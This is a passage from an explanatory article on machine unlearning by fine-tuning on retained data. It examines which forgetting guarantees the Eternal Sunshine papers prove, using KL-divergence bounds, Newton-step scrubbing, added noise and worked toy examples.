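# Unlearning by fine-tuning on the remaining data, and the forgetting guarantees of the Eternal Sunshine papers

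## What is unlearning by fine-tuning on the remaining data?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a model that has already learned from them. The simplest method is fine-tuning on the remaining data, which means removing the unwanted examples from the training set and continuing to train the model on the rest. *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the most widely used unlearning methods, but also reports that plain fine-tuning makes the model forget little.

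Much of the vocabulary for judging such methods comes from *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* by Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), the first of three papers they and their colleagues wrote on the subject between 2019 and 2021. The title alludes to a film in which a company erases people's memories on request.

### Why remove data from a trained model?

The usual reason for unlearning is legal. The European privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" (Article 17, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, 2016). The right has exceptions, such as when an organisation needs the data for scientific research or to meet a legal obligation, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*.

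A record can be erased from a database by deleting its row, but a neural network has no such row for each training example. It consists of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts a little for each batch of examples, and deleting the file that held an example leaves the weights unchanged. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* that networks memorise information about individual training examples as well as learning patterns common to many of them, and that outsiders can sometimes detect or extract the memorised information.

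The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, concluded in an opinion on AI models that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even when nobody designed the model to reproduce it. If a developer processed data unlawfully, an authority can order the developer to erase that part of the dataset or, where that is impossible, the whole dataset or even the model itself, provided the measure is proportionate. When assessing proportionality, the authority may consider whether the developer can repair the damage another way, and the Board gives retraining as an example. A developer facing such an order therefore has an interest in any method that achieves the same result as retraining for less money.

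Musicians have a similar question about their songs. *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026), written for musicians, discusses AI firms' claims that they can remove music from a model after training.

Some reasons for unlearning are unrelated to privacy. A developer may discover after training that some labels were wrong, that part of the data was systematically biased, or that somebody planted poisoned examples. In a backdoor attack, for instance, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels, so that the trained model misclassifies any image with the patch. In these cases, the developer mostly cares about how the model behaves on new inputs. Goel and colleagues therefore want unlearning to remove both the model's memory of the examples and any behaviour it generalised from them, and a method can succeed at one but fail at the other.

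### The forget set and the retrained model

The full training set is D. The forget set, D_f, is the part of D whose influence must be removed. The remaining data, D_r, is everything else in D, which many papers call the retain set. The original model is trained on all of D, and the retrained model is trained from scratch on D_r alone.

Most experiments use one of two kinds of forget set. In class-wise forgetting, the set contains every training example of one class, such as all the pictures of one person. In random forgetting, it is a random sample across classes, often a tenth of the data.

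Exact unlearning is any procedure whose output has the same distribution as the retrained model. Retraining from scratch qualifies trivially, but it is slow. *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that retraining a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, took about 43 minutes on CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, while fine-tuning it took about two and a half minutes. Retraining becomes less practical when it must be repeated for every deletion request, or when the original training took months.

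Approximate unlearning methods take less compute than retraining and aim to produce a model close to the retrained one. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 works on keeping data out of models or removing it afterwards, sorts these methods by whether they come with a proof, called a certificate. It has three groups: methods without a certificate, methods with one for convex problems (where any local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum), and methods with one that also covers non-convex models such as neural networks. Plain fine-tuning of a neural network belongs to the group without a certificate.

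Unlearning should produce a model that behaves like one retrained without the removed images, not one that gets those images wrong. Golatkar and colleagues removed 100 images of one class from the training data and retrained. The retrained networks misclassified only 15.3 percent of the removed images in a dataset of celebrity faces, and 19.3 percent in CIFAR-10. They classified the rest correctly because they had learned the class from other pictures. An unlearned model that misclassified all of the removed images would be further from the retrained model than one with 15 percent error, and an attacker could use the anomaly to identify which images somebody wanted gone.

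### Why forgetting is a claim about distributions

Training starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. Comparing the weights of one unlearned model with those of one retrained model is therefore a useless test of forgetting, because they would differ even if the forgetting were perfect.

Near agreement would not be enough either, because Goel and colleagues prove that two networks can be arbitrarily close in weights and test error and still differ greatly in fairness and in robustness to adversarial inputs.

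One can compare the whole range of weights that could have resulted from training. P(w | D) denotes the distribution of final weights over many training runs on D. Unlearning succeeds if the weights it produces have the same distribution as those from a process that never used the forget set D_f. If the two distributions match, no computation on the weights can reveal whether D_f was ever used.

To measure how far apart two distributions are, Golatkar and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q it is

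KL(P ‖ Q) = the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of ln(P(outcome) / Q(outcome)).

It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

A toy case makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose training can end in only two places, weights A or weights B. With the forget set in the data, 90 runs in 100 end at A. Without it, 50 in 100 do. Then

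KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats.

That divergence is the average strength, on a log scale, of the evidence from one look at the weights that the forget set was used. If an unlearning procedure shifts the weights slightly so that only 55 cases in 100 end at A, the divergence falls to about 0.005 nats, and one look provides almost no evidence.

If training were deterministic, each dataset would lead to exactly one set of weights, and any difference between the two sets of weights, however small, would make the divergence infinite. This is one reason why randomness, especially deliberately added noise, matters so much in the theory of forgetting.

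KL divergence is an average, so it can hide a rare outcome that gives the game away. The other common yardstick bounds every outcome separately. It comes from differential privacy, a framework for limiting what a computation reveals about any one person's data. As Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, define it, a procedure achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if there is some reference procedure, working from the remaining data only, such that for any outcome

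Pr[unlearned model gives it] ≤ e^ε × Pr[reference gives it] + δ,

and the same inequality holds with the two sides swapped. The outcome can be any set of possible weights. Here ε limits the ratio between the probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, an outcome that has a 1 percent chance under the reference can have at most about a 1.106 percent chance after unlearning.

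The reference need not be ordinary retraining, which matters when interpreting such certificates. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter definition in which the reference must be the retrained model. When both parameters are zero, their definition becomes exact unlearning.

The third yardstick is a membership inference attack, in which an attacker tries to guess from a model whether particular data was in its training set. In the toy case, suppose a coin flip decides whether the attacker receives a model from the original process or one trained without the forget set. The best strategy is to guess "trained with it" on seeing A and "trained without it" on seeing B. This guess is right 90 percent of the time for models from the original process and 50 percent of the time for models trained without the forget set, or 70 percent overall.

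| Chance of ending at A (reference: 50%) | KL divergence | Smallest ε, with δ = 0 | Best attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (no unlearning) | 0.37 nats | 1.61 | 70% |
| 55% (after a good nudge) | 0.005 nats | 0.11 | 52.5% |
| 50% (exact unlearning) | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Nobody can run this ideal attack on a real network with millions of weights, so experimenters use attacks that need less computation. Models tend to be more confident on data they were trained on, so Jia and colleagues train a small classifier to tell the model's confidence on remaining data from its confidence on test images. They then apply the classifier to the forget set and report the share of images it labels as unseen.

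For a network retrained without a random tenth of CIFAR-10, the attack classified 13.12 percent of the left-out images as not being training data. It mistook the other 87 percent for training data, presumably because a good classifier is confident on most new photographs too. The target for unlearning is therefore about 13 percent. Because the attack is so imprecise, it can miss a great deal, so reaching that target is at best necessary for forgetting, not sufficient.

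### The algorithm

Plain fine-tuning, as an unlearning method, fits in four lines:

1. Start from the original model's weights, w₀.
2. Draw a small batch of examples from D_r and compute gₜ, the gradient of the model's average loss on that batch.
3. Update the weights: wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − γ(gₜ + λwₜ).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of passes over D_r, then stop.

This is stochastic gradient descent, the same procedure that trains most networks. The learning rate γ sets the size of each step, and λ is the weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero. An epoch is one pass through the data.

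The fine-tuning loop never uses the forget set, which affects the final model only through the starting point w₀. Forgetting therefore depends on how thoroughly the later steps erase the influence of w₀. The loop doesn't check this and stops when the budget runs out, whether or not any forgetting has happened. The budget has to be small, because otherwise one might as well retrain.

Golatkar and colleagues describe their procedure in the paper's supplement. They first pre-trained a network on a related dataset that they did not intend to forget. They then trained it for 50 epochs on either CIFAR-10 or Lacuna-10, their dataset of face images of ten celebrities, at a learning rate of 0.01. For the fine-tuning baseline, they trained the resulting network on the remaining data for 10 more epochs, with the same learning rate and a weight decay of 0.0005.

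The main text describes the baseline's learning rate as "slightly large", on the idea that larger steps cause more forgetting, but the rate given in the supplement is the same as in the preceding training. At these settings, the decay term in the update above shrinks a weight by only five parts in a million per step, so any forgetting would have to come mainly from the gradients on the remaining data.

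The method's appeal is that it is much faster than retraining, and later work kept the fine-tuning roughly as short. Jia and colleagues also fine-tune for 10 epochs, which takes about 6 percent of the run time of retraining. Ding and colleagues report a ratio of about 1 to 32 between fine-tuning and retraining.

### Catastrophic forgetting, and what it does not erase

Unlearning by fine-tuning relies on catastrophic forgetting. When a neural network is trained on one task and then on another without revisiting the first, its accuracy on the first task often drops sharply. Researchers in continual learning, where a model has to learn tasks one after another, have put a lot of effort into preventing this. Unlearning by fine-tuning tries to exploit it, in the hope that a network trained for long enough without the forget set will lose what it learned from that data.

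The analogy has two problems. The first is that the task changes in continual learning but mostly stays the same here. In the experiment that removes 100 pictures of one celebrity from Lacuna-10, at least 300 other pictures of the same person stay in the remaining data and keep training the network to recognise that face. Little in the new training conflicts with what the network learned from the removed pictures. The analogy is closer when the forget set is an entire class, because no remaining example has that label. But no remaining example pairs a picture of that class with a different label either.

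The other problem would remain even if accuracy did collapse. Golatkar and colleagues distinguish forgetting a task from forgetting the data. A network can stop performing a task while its weights still hold information about the examples it learned the task from, so they reject even full catastrophic forgetting as a solution under their definition.

Their baseline called hiding shows the gap between what a network outputs and what its weights retain. It overwrites the part of the final layer that produces the score for one class. The network can then no longer predict that class, so its error on the class is 100 percent. The earlier layers are unchanged, including any filters that had specialised in recognising the class, so anyone with access to the weights can attach a new final layer and recover the information.

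This is why the Eternal Sunshine papers also measure relearn time, the number of epochs a network needs to learn the forget set again. If the network learns this data much faster than a model retrained without it, the information was probably still in the weights. However, slow relearning does not prove that the information is gone.

### Variants of the method

Many other unlearning methods also use fine-tuning. *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* (2025) traces the great majority of algorithms without a closed-form update to two mechanisms: fine-tuning on the remaining data and gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set. One simple hybrid spends half its epochs on ascent and half on fine-tuning to repair the damage. Two variants are closer to the plain method because they also train only on the remaining data.

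Goel and colleagues propose fine-tuning only the last k layers of the network and freezing the rest, a method they call CF-k, for catastrophic forgetting. Early layers tend to capture generic features such as edges and take the most computation to train, while later layers hold more dataset-specific information. Another method, EU-k, resets the last k layers to random values and trains them from scratch. EU stands for exact unlearning, but the unlearning is exact only in those layers, because the frozen layers keep any information they hold from the forget set.

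In a class-removal test on five classes of CIFAR-10, the original network assigned 98 percent of the removed class's training images to that class. This fell to 15.6 percent after CF-10, 2 percent after EU-10 and zero after full retraining. CF-10 took 5.2 seconds, EU-10 took 10.8 and full retraining took 12.3, so resetting the layers led to more forgetting but saved much less time. Class removal is also an easy test. When the same researchers swapped labels between two similar classes and then tried to unlearn the swapped examples, they could still detect the confusion after EU-1, which retrains the last layer completely.

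Jia and colleagues keep all layers trainable and change the objective. To the ordinary loss on the remaining data they add γ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, multiplied by a penalty strength γ (unrelated to the learning rate above). The penalty drives unimportant weights towards zero, and the resulting sparser network should retain fewer traces of the forgotten data. Their supporting theorem bounds the error of gradient ascent, so the evidence for fine-tuning is experimental.

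The version that worked best starts with a strong penalty and relaxes it as fine-tuning proceeds. With a random tenth of CIFAR-10 as the forget set, the network had 5.35 percent error on the forgotten images, compared with 5.41 percent for a retrained model. The membership attack labelled 12.71 percent of those images as unseen, compared with 13.12 percent after retraining. Fine-tuning took two and a half minutes, while retraining took 42. However, it was less accurate on new images, at 91.3 percent compared with 94.4 percent for the retrained model. With a constant penalty, that accuracy fell to 87.3 percent.

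## What does the first Eternal Sunshine paper prove, and about which method?

Error rates, membership attacks and relearn time each detect only one kind of trace, and a cleverer attacker might find one they miss. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar and colleagues derive a limit on what any attacker can learn, including one who has the weights. The limit applies to a method they call scrubbing, which shifts the weights by a computed amount, adds random noise, or does both. The paper uses fine-tuning on the remaining data only as a baseline and proves no limit on what that method leaves behind.

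### What counts as forgetting

A scrubbing procedure S takes the weights w of the original model and returns new weights S(w), which it may compute using the forget set. An attacker then calculates something from the new weights, and Golatkar and colleagues call this calculation a readout function, f. Its output could be the model's error on some images, the model's confidence, its relearn time, or the full list of weights.

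Their Definition 1 calls S an optimal scrubbing function for f if there is another function S₀, which does not depend on the forget set, such that

KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | D_r) ) = 0.

The first distribution is what the attacker sees if the developer trains on all the data and then scrubs. The second is what the attacker would see if the developer had trained only on the remaining data and then applied S₀. Forgetting means the two distributions are identical.

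An attacker can still guess things about the forget set from the remaining data. If the remaining images are faces with two eyes, for example, the removed images probably are too. The definition only concerns what the attacker learns beyond this.

Golatkar and colleagues describe S₀ as a certificate of forgetting. If scrubbing adds noise, the scrubbed model will not match a clean retrained model, but it may well match a retrained model with the same noise added. S₀ allows for this by modifying the retrained model before the comparison. However, the resulting reference can be a worse model than the retrained one. In the extreme case, S and S₀ both discard the weights and return the same fixed numbers, which satisfies the definition perfectly but leaves a useless model.

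S₀ must not depend on the forget set, because otherwise a developer could achieve zero divergence without removing anything. If S did nothing, and S₀ ignored the weights it received and trained a new model on the full dataset D, both distributions would be that of ordinary models trained on D.

The definition resembles differential privacy but is less strict, because it covers only the chosen forget set and the developer can meet it after training. The developer can therefore train a network in the ordinary way and handle forgetting only when somebody asks for it.

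### From a divergence to an attacker's knowledge

In practice the divergence will rarely be exactly zero, so it matters what a small positive value means. Suppose the attacker wants to know some fact Y about the forget set, such as whether a particular person was in it. The mutual information I(Y; f(S(w))) measures how much the readout reduces the attacker's uncertainty about Y on average. Proposition 1 limits it:

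I(Y; f(S(w))) ≤ average over D_f of KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | D_r) ).

The remaining data is fixed here and the forget set is random, so the average is taken over all the forget sets that might have been in the training data.

The proof takes two steps. First, Y can affect the readout only through the forget set, so the readout cannot carry more information about Y than about the forget set. Second, the readout's information about the forget set equals the average divergence between the readout's distribution for one particular forget set and its distribution averaged over all of them. Replacing the averaged distribution with any other fixed reference cannot reduce the average divergence. Here the reference is the distribution that S₀ produces from the remaining data, which is fixed only because S₀ does not depend on the forget set. With the cheating S₀ above, the reference would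 change with every forget set and the inequality would not follow.

A yes-or-no fact with even odds carries ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of information. If the bound is 0.005 nats, an attacker can guess the answer correctly at most about 55 percent of the time. A bound above 0.69 nats does not restrict the attacker's guess at all, and the bounds for real networks run to thousands of nats.

A developer cannot know which readout an attacker will choose. Lemma 1 deals with this. For every function f,

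KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | D_r) ) ≤ KL( P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | D_r) ).

A readout can hide a difference between weights by giving the same result for both, but it cannot create a difference that the weights did not contain. In the earlier toy case, where training ends at weights A or B and the divergence is 0.37 nats, a readout that gives the same answer for A and B has a divergence of zero, and one that separates them has a divergence of 0.37, the maximum for any readout. Bounding the divergence between the distributions of the weights is therefore enough to cover every attack.

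The lemma holds only in this direction. If a model matches the retrained model on one readout, that is no evidence that it matches on the others, as the hiding baseline shows.

The bound covers every attack, including unrealistic ones. Golatkar and colleagues concede that their framework assumes an attacker who knows the whole training procedure and could, for example, simulate every possible training run. A real attacker would probably extract much less than the bound allows. They suggest studying limited, realistic sets of readout functions as future work.

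### Forgetting has a price

The divergence is easy to reduce if the model's quality does not matter. Golatkar and colleagues give the example of adding Gaussian noise of the same size to the weights in S and S₀. As long as the weights are bounded, the divergence tends to zero as the noise grows. Enough noise hides any difference between the two models, but it also destroys everything else they learned.

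The quantity to minimise is therefore a weighted sum, which they call the Forgetting Lagrangian:

L = average of L_Dr(S(w)) + λ · KL( P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | D_r) ).

L_Dr is the loss on the remaining data, so the first term measures how much scrubbing damages the useful part of the model. The second term measures how much information about the forget set could remain. λ sets the trade-off between them, so with a larger λ, the best procedure forgets more and performs worse. This λ is unrelated to the weight decay in the fine-tuning algorithm.

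The first term is easy to estimate by running the model on data. The second involves the distribution of weights over all possible training runs, which nobody can write down for a neural network. The rest of the theory is about working around this problem.

### Comparing runs with the same random seed

A random seed determines both the initial weights and the order in which training uses the examples. Once the seed s is fixed, the same data always produces the same weights. Proposition 2, the local forgetting bound, uses this to replace one hard comparison with many easy ones:

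KL( P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | D_r) ) ≤ average over s of KL( P(S(w) | D, s) ‖ P(S₀(w) | D_r, s) ).

The left side compares two distributions of possible models. The right side compares pairs of models that share a seed, one trained with the forget set and one without, and averages over the pairs. The inequality holds because mixing distributions can reduce the differences between them but cannot increase them.

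Golatkar and colleagues make two assumptions to keep the right side small. The first is that the forget set is a small part of the data, since otherwise retraining would make more sense. The second is that training is stable, meaning that two runs with the same seed end at nearby weights if their datasets differ by a few examples.

Even when the bound is correct, it can greatly overstate the divergence. Suppose there are only two seeds. With the forget set, seed 1 leads to weights A and seed 2 to weights B. Without the forget set, seed 1 leads to B and seed 2 to A. Either way, an attacker who does not know the seed sees A half the time and B half the time and learns nothing, so the true divergence is zero. But for each seed the two models differ, so the local bound is infinite.

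The bound becomes a usable formula when the noise is Gaussian. Let scrubbing be S(w) = h(w) + n, where h is some deterministic change to the weights and n is noise, and let the certificate be S₀(w) = w + n′. Both noises have mean zero and the same covariance matrix Σ, which sets how much noise goes in each direction. With the seed fixed, the two distributions in each pair are then Gaussian clouds of the same shape with different centres, and the divergence between such clouds has a simple form:

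KL( P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | D_r) ) ≤ ½ · average over s of (h(w) − w′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(w) − w′).

Here w is the original model and w′ is the model retrained with the same seed. For a model with a single weight and noise of standard deviation σ, the expression inside the average, including the factor of ½, is (h(w) − w′)² / 2σ². It depends only on the distance between the scrubbed model h(w) and the retrained model w′, measured in units of σ. If the two noise distributions have different shapes, the exact formula has extra terms for the mismatch.

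The formula suggests bringing h(w) closer to w′, adding noise in the directions where they still differ, or doing both. Adding noise in directions where they already match reduces accuracy without improving forgetting.

The bound has two limitations. First, the certificate adds noise to the retrained model, so even a bound of zero means only that the scrubbed model is indistinguishable from a *noisy* retrained model. Second, the formula includes w′, so calculating the bound for a given network requires retraining it, as Golatkar and colleagues did. This is fine for testing a method in the laboratory, but a developer who has already retrained in response to a deletion request no longer needs to unlearn.

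### The shift that reproduces retraining

Proposition 3 describes one situation in which h(w) can be made to equal w′ without retraining. The loss on the full data and the loss on the remaining data must both be quadratic, so each is a bowl with constant curvature. Training must also follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

Let a be the lowest point of the loss on all the data and A its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the bowl's curvature. Let b and B be the same for the loss on the remaining data. With the learning rate set to one, training for a time t from initial weights w₀ leads to

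w = a + e^(−At) (w₀ − a) with the forget set, and

w′ = b + e^(−Bt) (w₀ − b) without it.

In both cases the distance to the lowest point shrinks exponentially, and it shrinks fastest in the directions with the most curvature. The developer has w and wants w′. The initial weights need not be on file, because the first equation can be solved for them:

w₀ = a + e^(At) (w − a).

Substituting this into the second equation gives the scrubbing function:

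h(w) = b + e^(−Bt) [ e^(At) (w − a) + a − b ].

In effect, this calculation rewinds training to its starting point and replays it on the remaining data. Under these assumptions, it arrives exactly at w′ for every starting point and every training time. Every pair of models in the local forgetting bound therefore matches, so the divergence is zero and the shift achieves exact unlearning without noise.

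Golatkar and colleagues write the same function in terms of d = w − a and d_r = w − b, the distances from the current weights to the two lowest points:

h(w) = w + e^(−Bt) e^(At) d + e^(−Bt) (d_r − d) − d_r.

The printed proposition has d − d_r in the third term, which is a sign error. The last line of the appendix proof has the correct sign.

If training continues until it converges, the starting point no longer matters and w′ is simply b. The formula then reduces to

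h(w) = w − B⁻¹ ∇L_Dr(w),

where ∇L_Dr is the gradient of the loss on the remaining data. This is a Newton step, a classical method in optimisation. Dividing the gradient by the curvature gives the exact distance to the bottom of a quadratic bowl, so one step is enough. It requires that B have an inverse, so the bowl must curve upwards in every direction.

The Newton step does not need the remaining data. At the minimum of the full loss the gradient is zero, so the gradient on the remaining data is the negative of the gradient on the forget set. The Hessian on the remaining data is the full Hessian, A, minus the Hessian on the forget set. A developer who stored A at the end of training can therefore calculate the step with no data other than the forget set. Fine-tuning, by contrast, uses only the remaining data.

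A model with one weight, w, shows how this works. Let the data be ten numbers with a mean of 3, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared distances between w and each number. The loss is lowest when w equals the mean, so a = 3, and the curvature is A = 10 because each number contributes 1. Somebody then asks the developer to forget one of the numbers, a 12. The other nine have a mean of 2, so b = 2 and B = 9.

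The converged original model has w = 3. The gradient on the remaining data there is 9 × (3 − 2) = 9, and dividing by the curvature, also 9, gives 1. The Newton step therefore moves w from 3 to 2, exactly where retraining would have ended. The forget set gives the same step. Its gradient at w = 3 is 3 − 12 = −9, which becomes 9 with the sign reversed. Its curvature is 1, and subtracting that from the full data's curvature of 10 leaves 9.

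Suppose instead that training started from w₀ = 0 and stopped early, at t = 0.1. The original model would have reached 1.896 and the retrained model 1.187. The full formula takes 1.896 to 1.187. The Newton step would take it to 2, which is the right answer for a model trained to convergence but far from one that stopped at the same time. (With the printed sign, the formula would give 0.374.)

The rewinding is sensitive to error in practice because the factor e^(At) grows very quickly with training time. If real training did not follow the idealised path exactly, the formula magnifies the discrepancy and may diverge. To limit this, Golatkar and colleagues replace the product e^(−Bt)e^(At) with e^((A−B)t), which is exact only when the order of multiplying A and B does not matter. They also cap A − B so that the factor cannot exceed e, about 2.7, in any direction.

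### How much noise to add when the shift is inexact

Real losses are not quadratic and real training takes finitely many steps, so h(w) will usually differ from w′. Adding noise can hide this difference. Proposition 4 gives the best amount of noise, assuming that the error h(w) − w′ is normally distributed with mean zero and covariance Σ_h, and that the loss on the remaining data is roughly quadratic near h(w).

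Under those assumptions the Forgetting Lagrangian, with the local bound in place of the true divergence, becomes

L_Dr(h(w)) + ½ tr(BΣ) + ½ λ tr(Σ⁻¹ Σ_h),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The middle term is the extra loss that the noise causes, and it grows with the noise. The last term is λ times the information bound, and it shrinks with the noise. Setting the derivative with respect to Σ to zero gives the best compromise:

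ΣBΣ = λ Σ_h.

If the error is equally large in every direction, with standard deviation σ_h, the solution is Σ = σ_h √λ B^(−1/2). This adds less noise where the loss curves steeply and more where it is flat, because moving the weights in a flat direction changes the loss less. For example, with σ_h = 0.1, λ = 1 and curvatures of 100 and 1 in two directions, the best noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the steep direction and about 0.32 in the flat one.

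In the example with ten numbers, suppose that the calculated shift typically misses the target by 0.05, and take λ = 1. The best noise has a variance of 0.05/√9 ≈ 0.017, or a standard deviation of about 0.13. The information bound is 0.075 nats, and the noise raises the average loss by 0.075. A developer who skipped the shift and used only noise would have to cover a distance of 1 instead of 0.05. The best noise would then have a standard deviation of 0.58, the bound would be 1.5 nats, and the loss would rise by 1.5, so the bound and the loss increase would both be twenty times larger than with the shift.

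Golatkar and colleagues tested the combination of shift and noise on logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss is not quadratic. They tried to make it forget one of the two clusters of points that made up a class. The model has so few weights that they could train it 100 times with different seeds and compare the resulting distributions directly. After scrubbing, the distributions with and without the cluster overlapped almost perfectly, and they report that less than 1 nat of information remained accessible. A limit of 1 nat would still allow a yes-or-no fact to leak, so the overlap is the more convincing evidence. They stopped training after ten epochs, before the model converged, and found that it was critical to use the formula that includes the training time instead of the plain Newton step.

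### Which method has the guarantee?

Proposition 1, Lemma 1 and Proposition 2 hold for any training algorithm and any way of scrubbing, but they only relate one unknown quantity to another, so they give no guarantee until someone bounds the divergence. Proposition 3 bounds it for the exact shift, under strict assumptions, and the Gaussian formula bounds it for a shift plus noise when the retrained model is available for comparison. The second paper in the series, *Forgetting Outside the Box* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2020), also describes the first paper's method as a shift in weight space plus added noise, with an upper bound on the information that remains.

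For deep networks, Golatkar and colleagues dropped the shift from the first paper's method, setting h(w) = w and relying on noise alone, because they found their approximation of the curvature too crude for a full Newton step. In the second paper, they raise a more basic problem. When a network has more parameters than training examples, the Hessian has no inverse, so the Newton step is undefined.

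The first paper's forgetting guarantees do not apply to plain fine-tuning on the remaining data, which is one of four baselines it compares with its own methods. The others are gradient ascent on the forget set, training with random labels for the forget set, and hiding. Golatkar and colleagues state that these baselines "do not come with an upper bound" on the remaining information, so it is unclear how much each removes. They leave the information bound blank for the baselines and judge them by error, confidence and relearn time.

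The Gaussian formula gives no useful bound for plain fine-tuning, because fine-tuning adds no noise. Given a fixed order of batches, fine-tuning is also a deterministic function from old weights to new ones, so it could take the place of h. But with one weight, the bound is the squared remaining distance divided by 2σ², and plain fine-tuning has σ = 0, so any remaining distance makes the bound infinite.

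In the example with ten numbers, fine-tuning starts from w = 3 and takes steps of gradient descent on the nine remaining numbers. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step reduces the distance between w and its target, 2, by 9 percent. The table gives the bound for several amounts of noise added at the end.

| What the developer does | Distance left | Bound, σ = 0.1 | Bound, σ = 0.01 | Bound, σ = 0.0001 | Bound, no noise |
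|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 50 nats | 5,000 nats | 50 million nats | infinite |
| 10 steps of fine-tuning | 0.39 | 7.6 nats | 758 nats | 7.6 million nats | infinite |
| 100 steps of fine-tuning | 0.00008 | below 0.000001 nats | 0.00003 nats | 0.32 nats | infinite |
| Exact Newton step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After 100 steps the model is accurate enough for any ordinary purpose. Without noise, however, there is no finite bound, and in this example the weight does leak the number that the developer was supposed to forget. An attacker who knows the nine remaining numbers, the learning rate and the number of steps only has to read the weight to enough decimal places. The weight is 2.00008, and dividing the excess over 2 by 0.91¹⁰⁰ shows that the original weight was 3. The ten numbers therefore summed to 30, and the nine sum to 18, so the missing number was 12. Adding noise with a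 standard deviation of 0.01 would hide the excess and make the bound negligible.

An infinite bound does not always mean a leak, as the example with the two swapped seeds shows. In a real network, the randomness of training might blur the traces of the forget set even if the developer adds no noise. The formula can't be used to tell whether this happens, so how much information remains after plain fine-tuning of a network is an open question.

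Adding Gaussian noise after fine-tuning would make the bound finite, but calculating it would still require knowing the distance to the retrained model. A formula gives that distance in the toy example. For a network, one has to either retrain to measure it or find a theorem that limits it in advance, and the first paper has no such theorem for fine-tuning.

Later citations make this easy to miss. Jia and colleagues cite *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* for "finetuning-based approximate unlearning" and list it as representative work for both fine-tuning and Fisher forgetting, the noise-only version of scrubbing. Ding and colleagues also cite it for both methods, although elsewhere in the same paper they describe it as an information-based procedure for removing knowledge from the weights. The citations are fair because *Eternal Sunshine* includes a fine-tuning experiment. But a reader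 who follows one of them to learn about fine-tuning will find many theorems about forgetting, and could easily assume that they apply to fine-tuning.

In the second paper, Golatkar and colleagues themselves write that the fine-tuning baseline "does not actually remove information from the weights".

*What Graph Unlearning Cannot Erase* (2026), a study of removing cyberattack data from models of electric vehicle charging networks, notes that fine-tuning has no theoretical bound on its distance from retraining, and measures the distance instead. It tests fine-tuning for 10, 25, 50 and 100 epochs. The researchers chose these budgets in advance because an operator who has to unlearn something will not have a retrained model to show which budget comes closest.

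## Do these guarantees survive in a deep network?

The first paper's bounds are useful only if they are small, and their size depends on assumptions that a deep network satisfies partly or not at all. In the logistic regression example, less than 1 nat of information remained, but the bounds Golatkar and colleagues report for image classifiers range from a few thousand to several hundred thousand nats.

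### What happens to each assumption

The theory assumes a small forget set, and the bound grows with the size of that set. When Golatkar and colleagues increased the forget set from a single image to all 404 training images of a class, keeping the noise setting fixed, the bound rose with the number of images. Forgetting an entire CIFAR-10 class means removing a tenth of the data, which badly strains the assumption that the forget set is small.

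Training also has to be stable. The first paper concedes that it may not be when a large network trains for many epochs, and cites evidence that slight disturbances early in training can lead to very different final weights. Its remedy is to pre-train the network on other data. The original and retrained models then start from the same fairly good weights and train for less time, so their final weights should be closer together. According to the supplement, this greatly improves the bound.

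Using pre-training also means assuming that nobody will ask the developer to forget the pre-training data. The face classifier was first trained on Lacuna-100, which contains pictures of 100 other celebrities, and the bound covers none of them. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, object to a similar assumption in the third Eternal Sunshine paper because it fails in important applications such as healthcare.

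Even with pre-training, it is unclear how close the two models end up. The first paper's supplement describes them as close, but *Forgetting Outside the Box*, which uses much smaller training sets, attributes the poor results of Golatkar and colleagues' earlier method to the "large distance" between the models.

An experimenter can easily arrange the shared random seed by reusing it when retraining with other images in place of the removed ones. But the theorem requires an average over many seeds. According to the supplement, Golatkar and colleagues computed the bound with a single seed, although their results table gives means and standard deviations over three. With so few pairs of models, the published figures are estimates of the bound, not proven limits. Some are also very uncertain, such as 33,400 nats with a standard deviation of 16,700.

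The supplement plots the loss on the remaining data along the straight line from the original model to the retrained one, as evidence that the loss is roughly quadratic. The curve is convex and almost flat, which is encouraging. But the plot covers only the direction the shift should take. The noise goes in every direction, and a network with a million weights has a million independent ones.

Gradient flow is a worse fit because real training takes finite steps on random batches. The noise needed to mask the resulting error depends on σ_h, the error's typical size. Finding σ_h for a given network requires retraining it, so in practice the developer has to choose a value.

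The shift also requires the inverse of the Hessian. For a deep network, the Hessian is impractical to compute, and the loss may have negative curvature in some directions, where a Newton step can move uphill. The researchers therefore dropped the shift.

### Noise without the shift

In place of the Hessian, Golatkar and colleagues use the Fisher information matrix:

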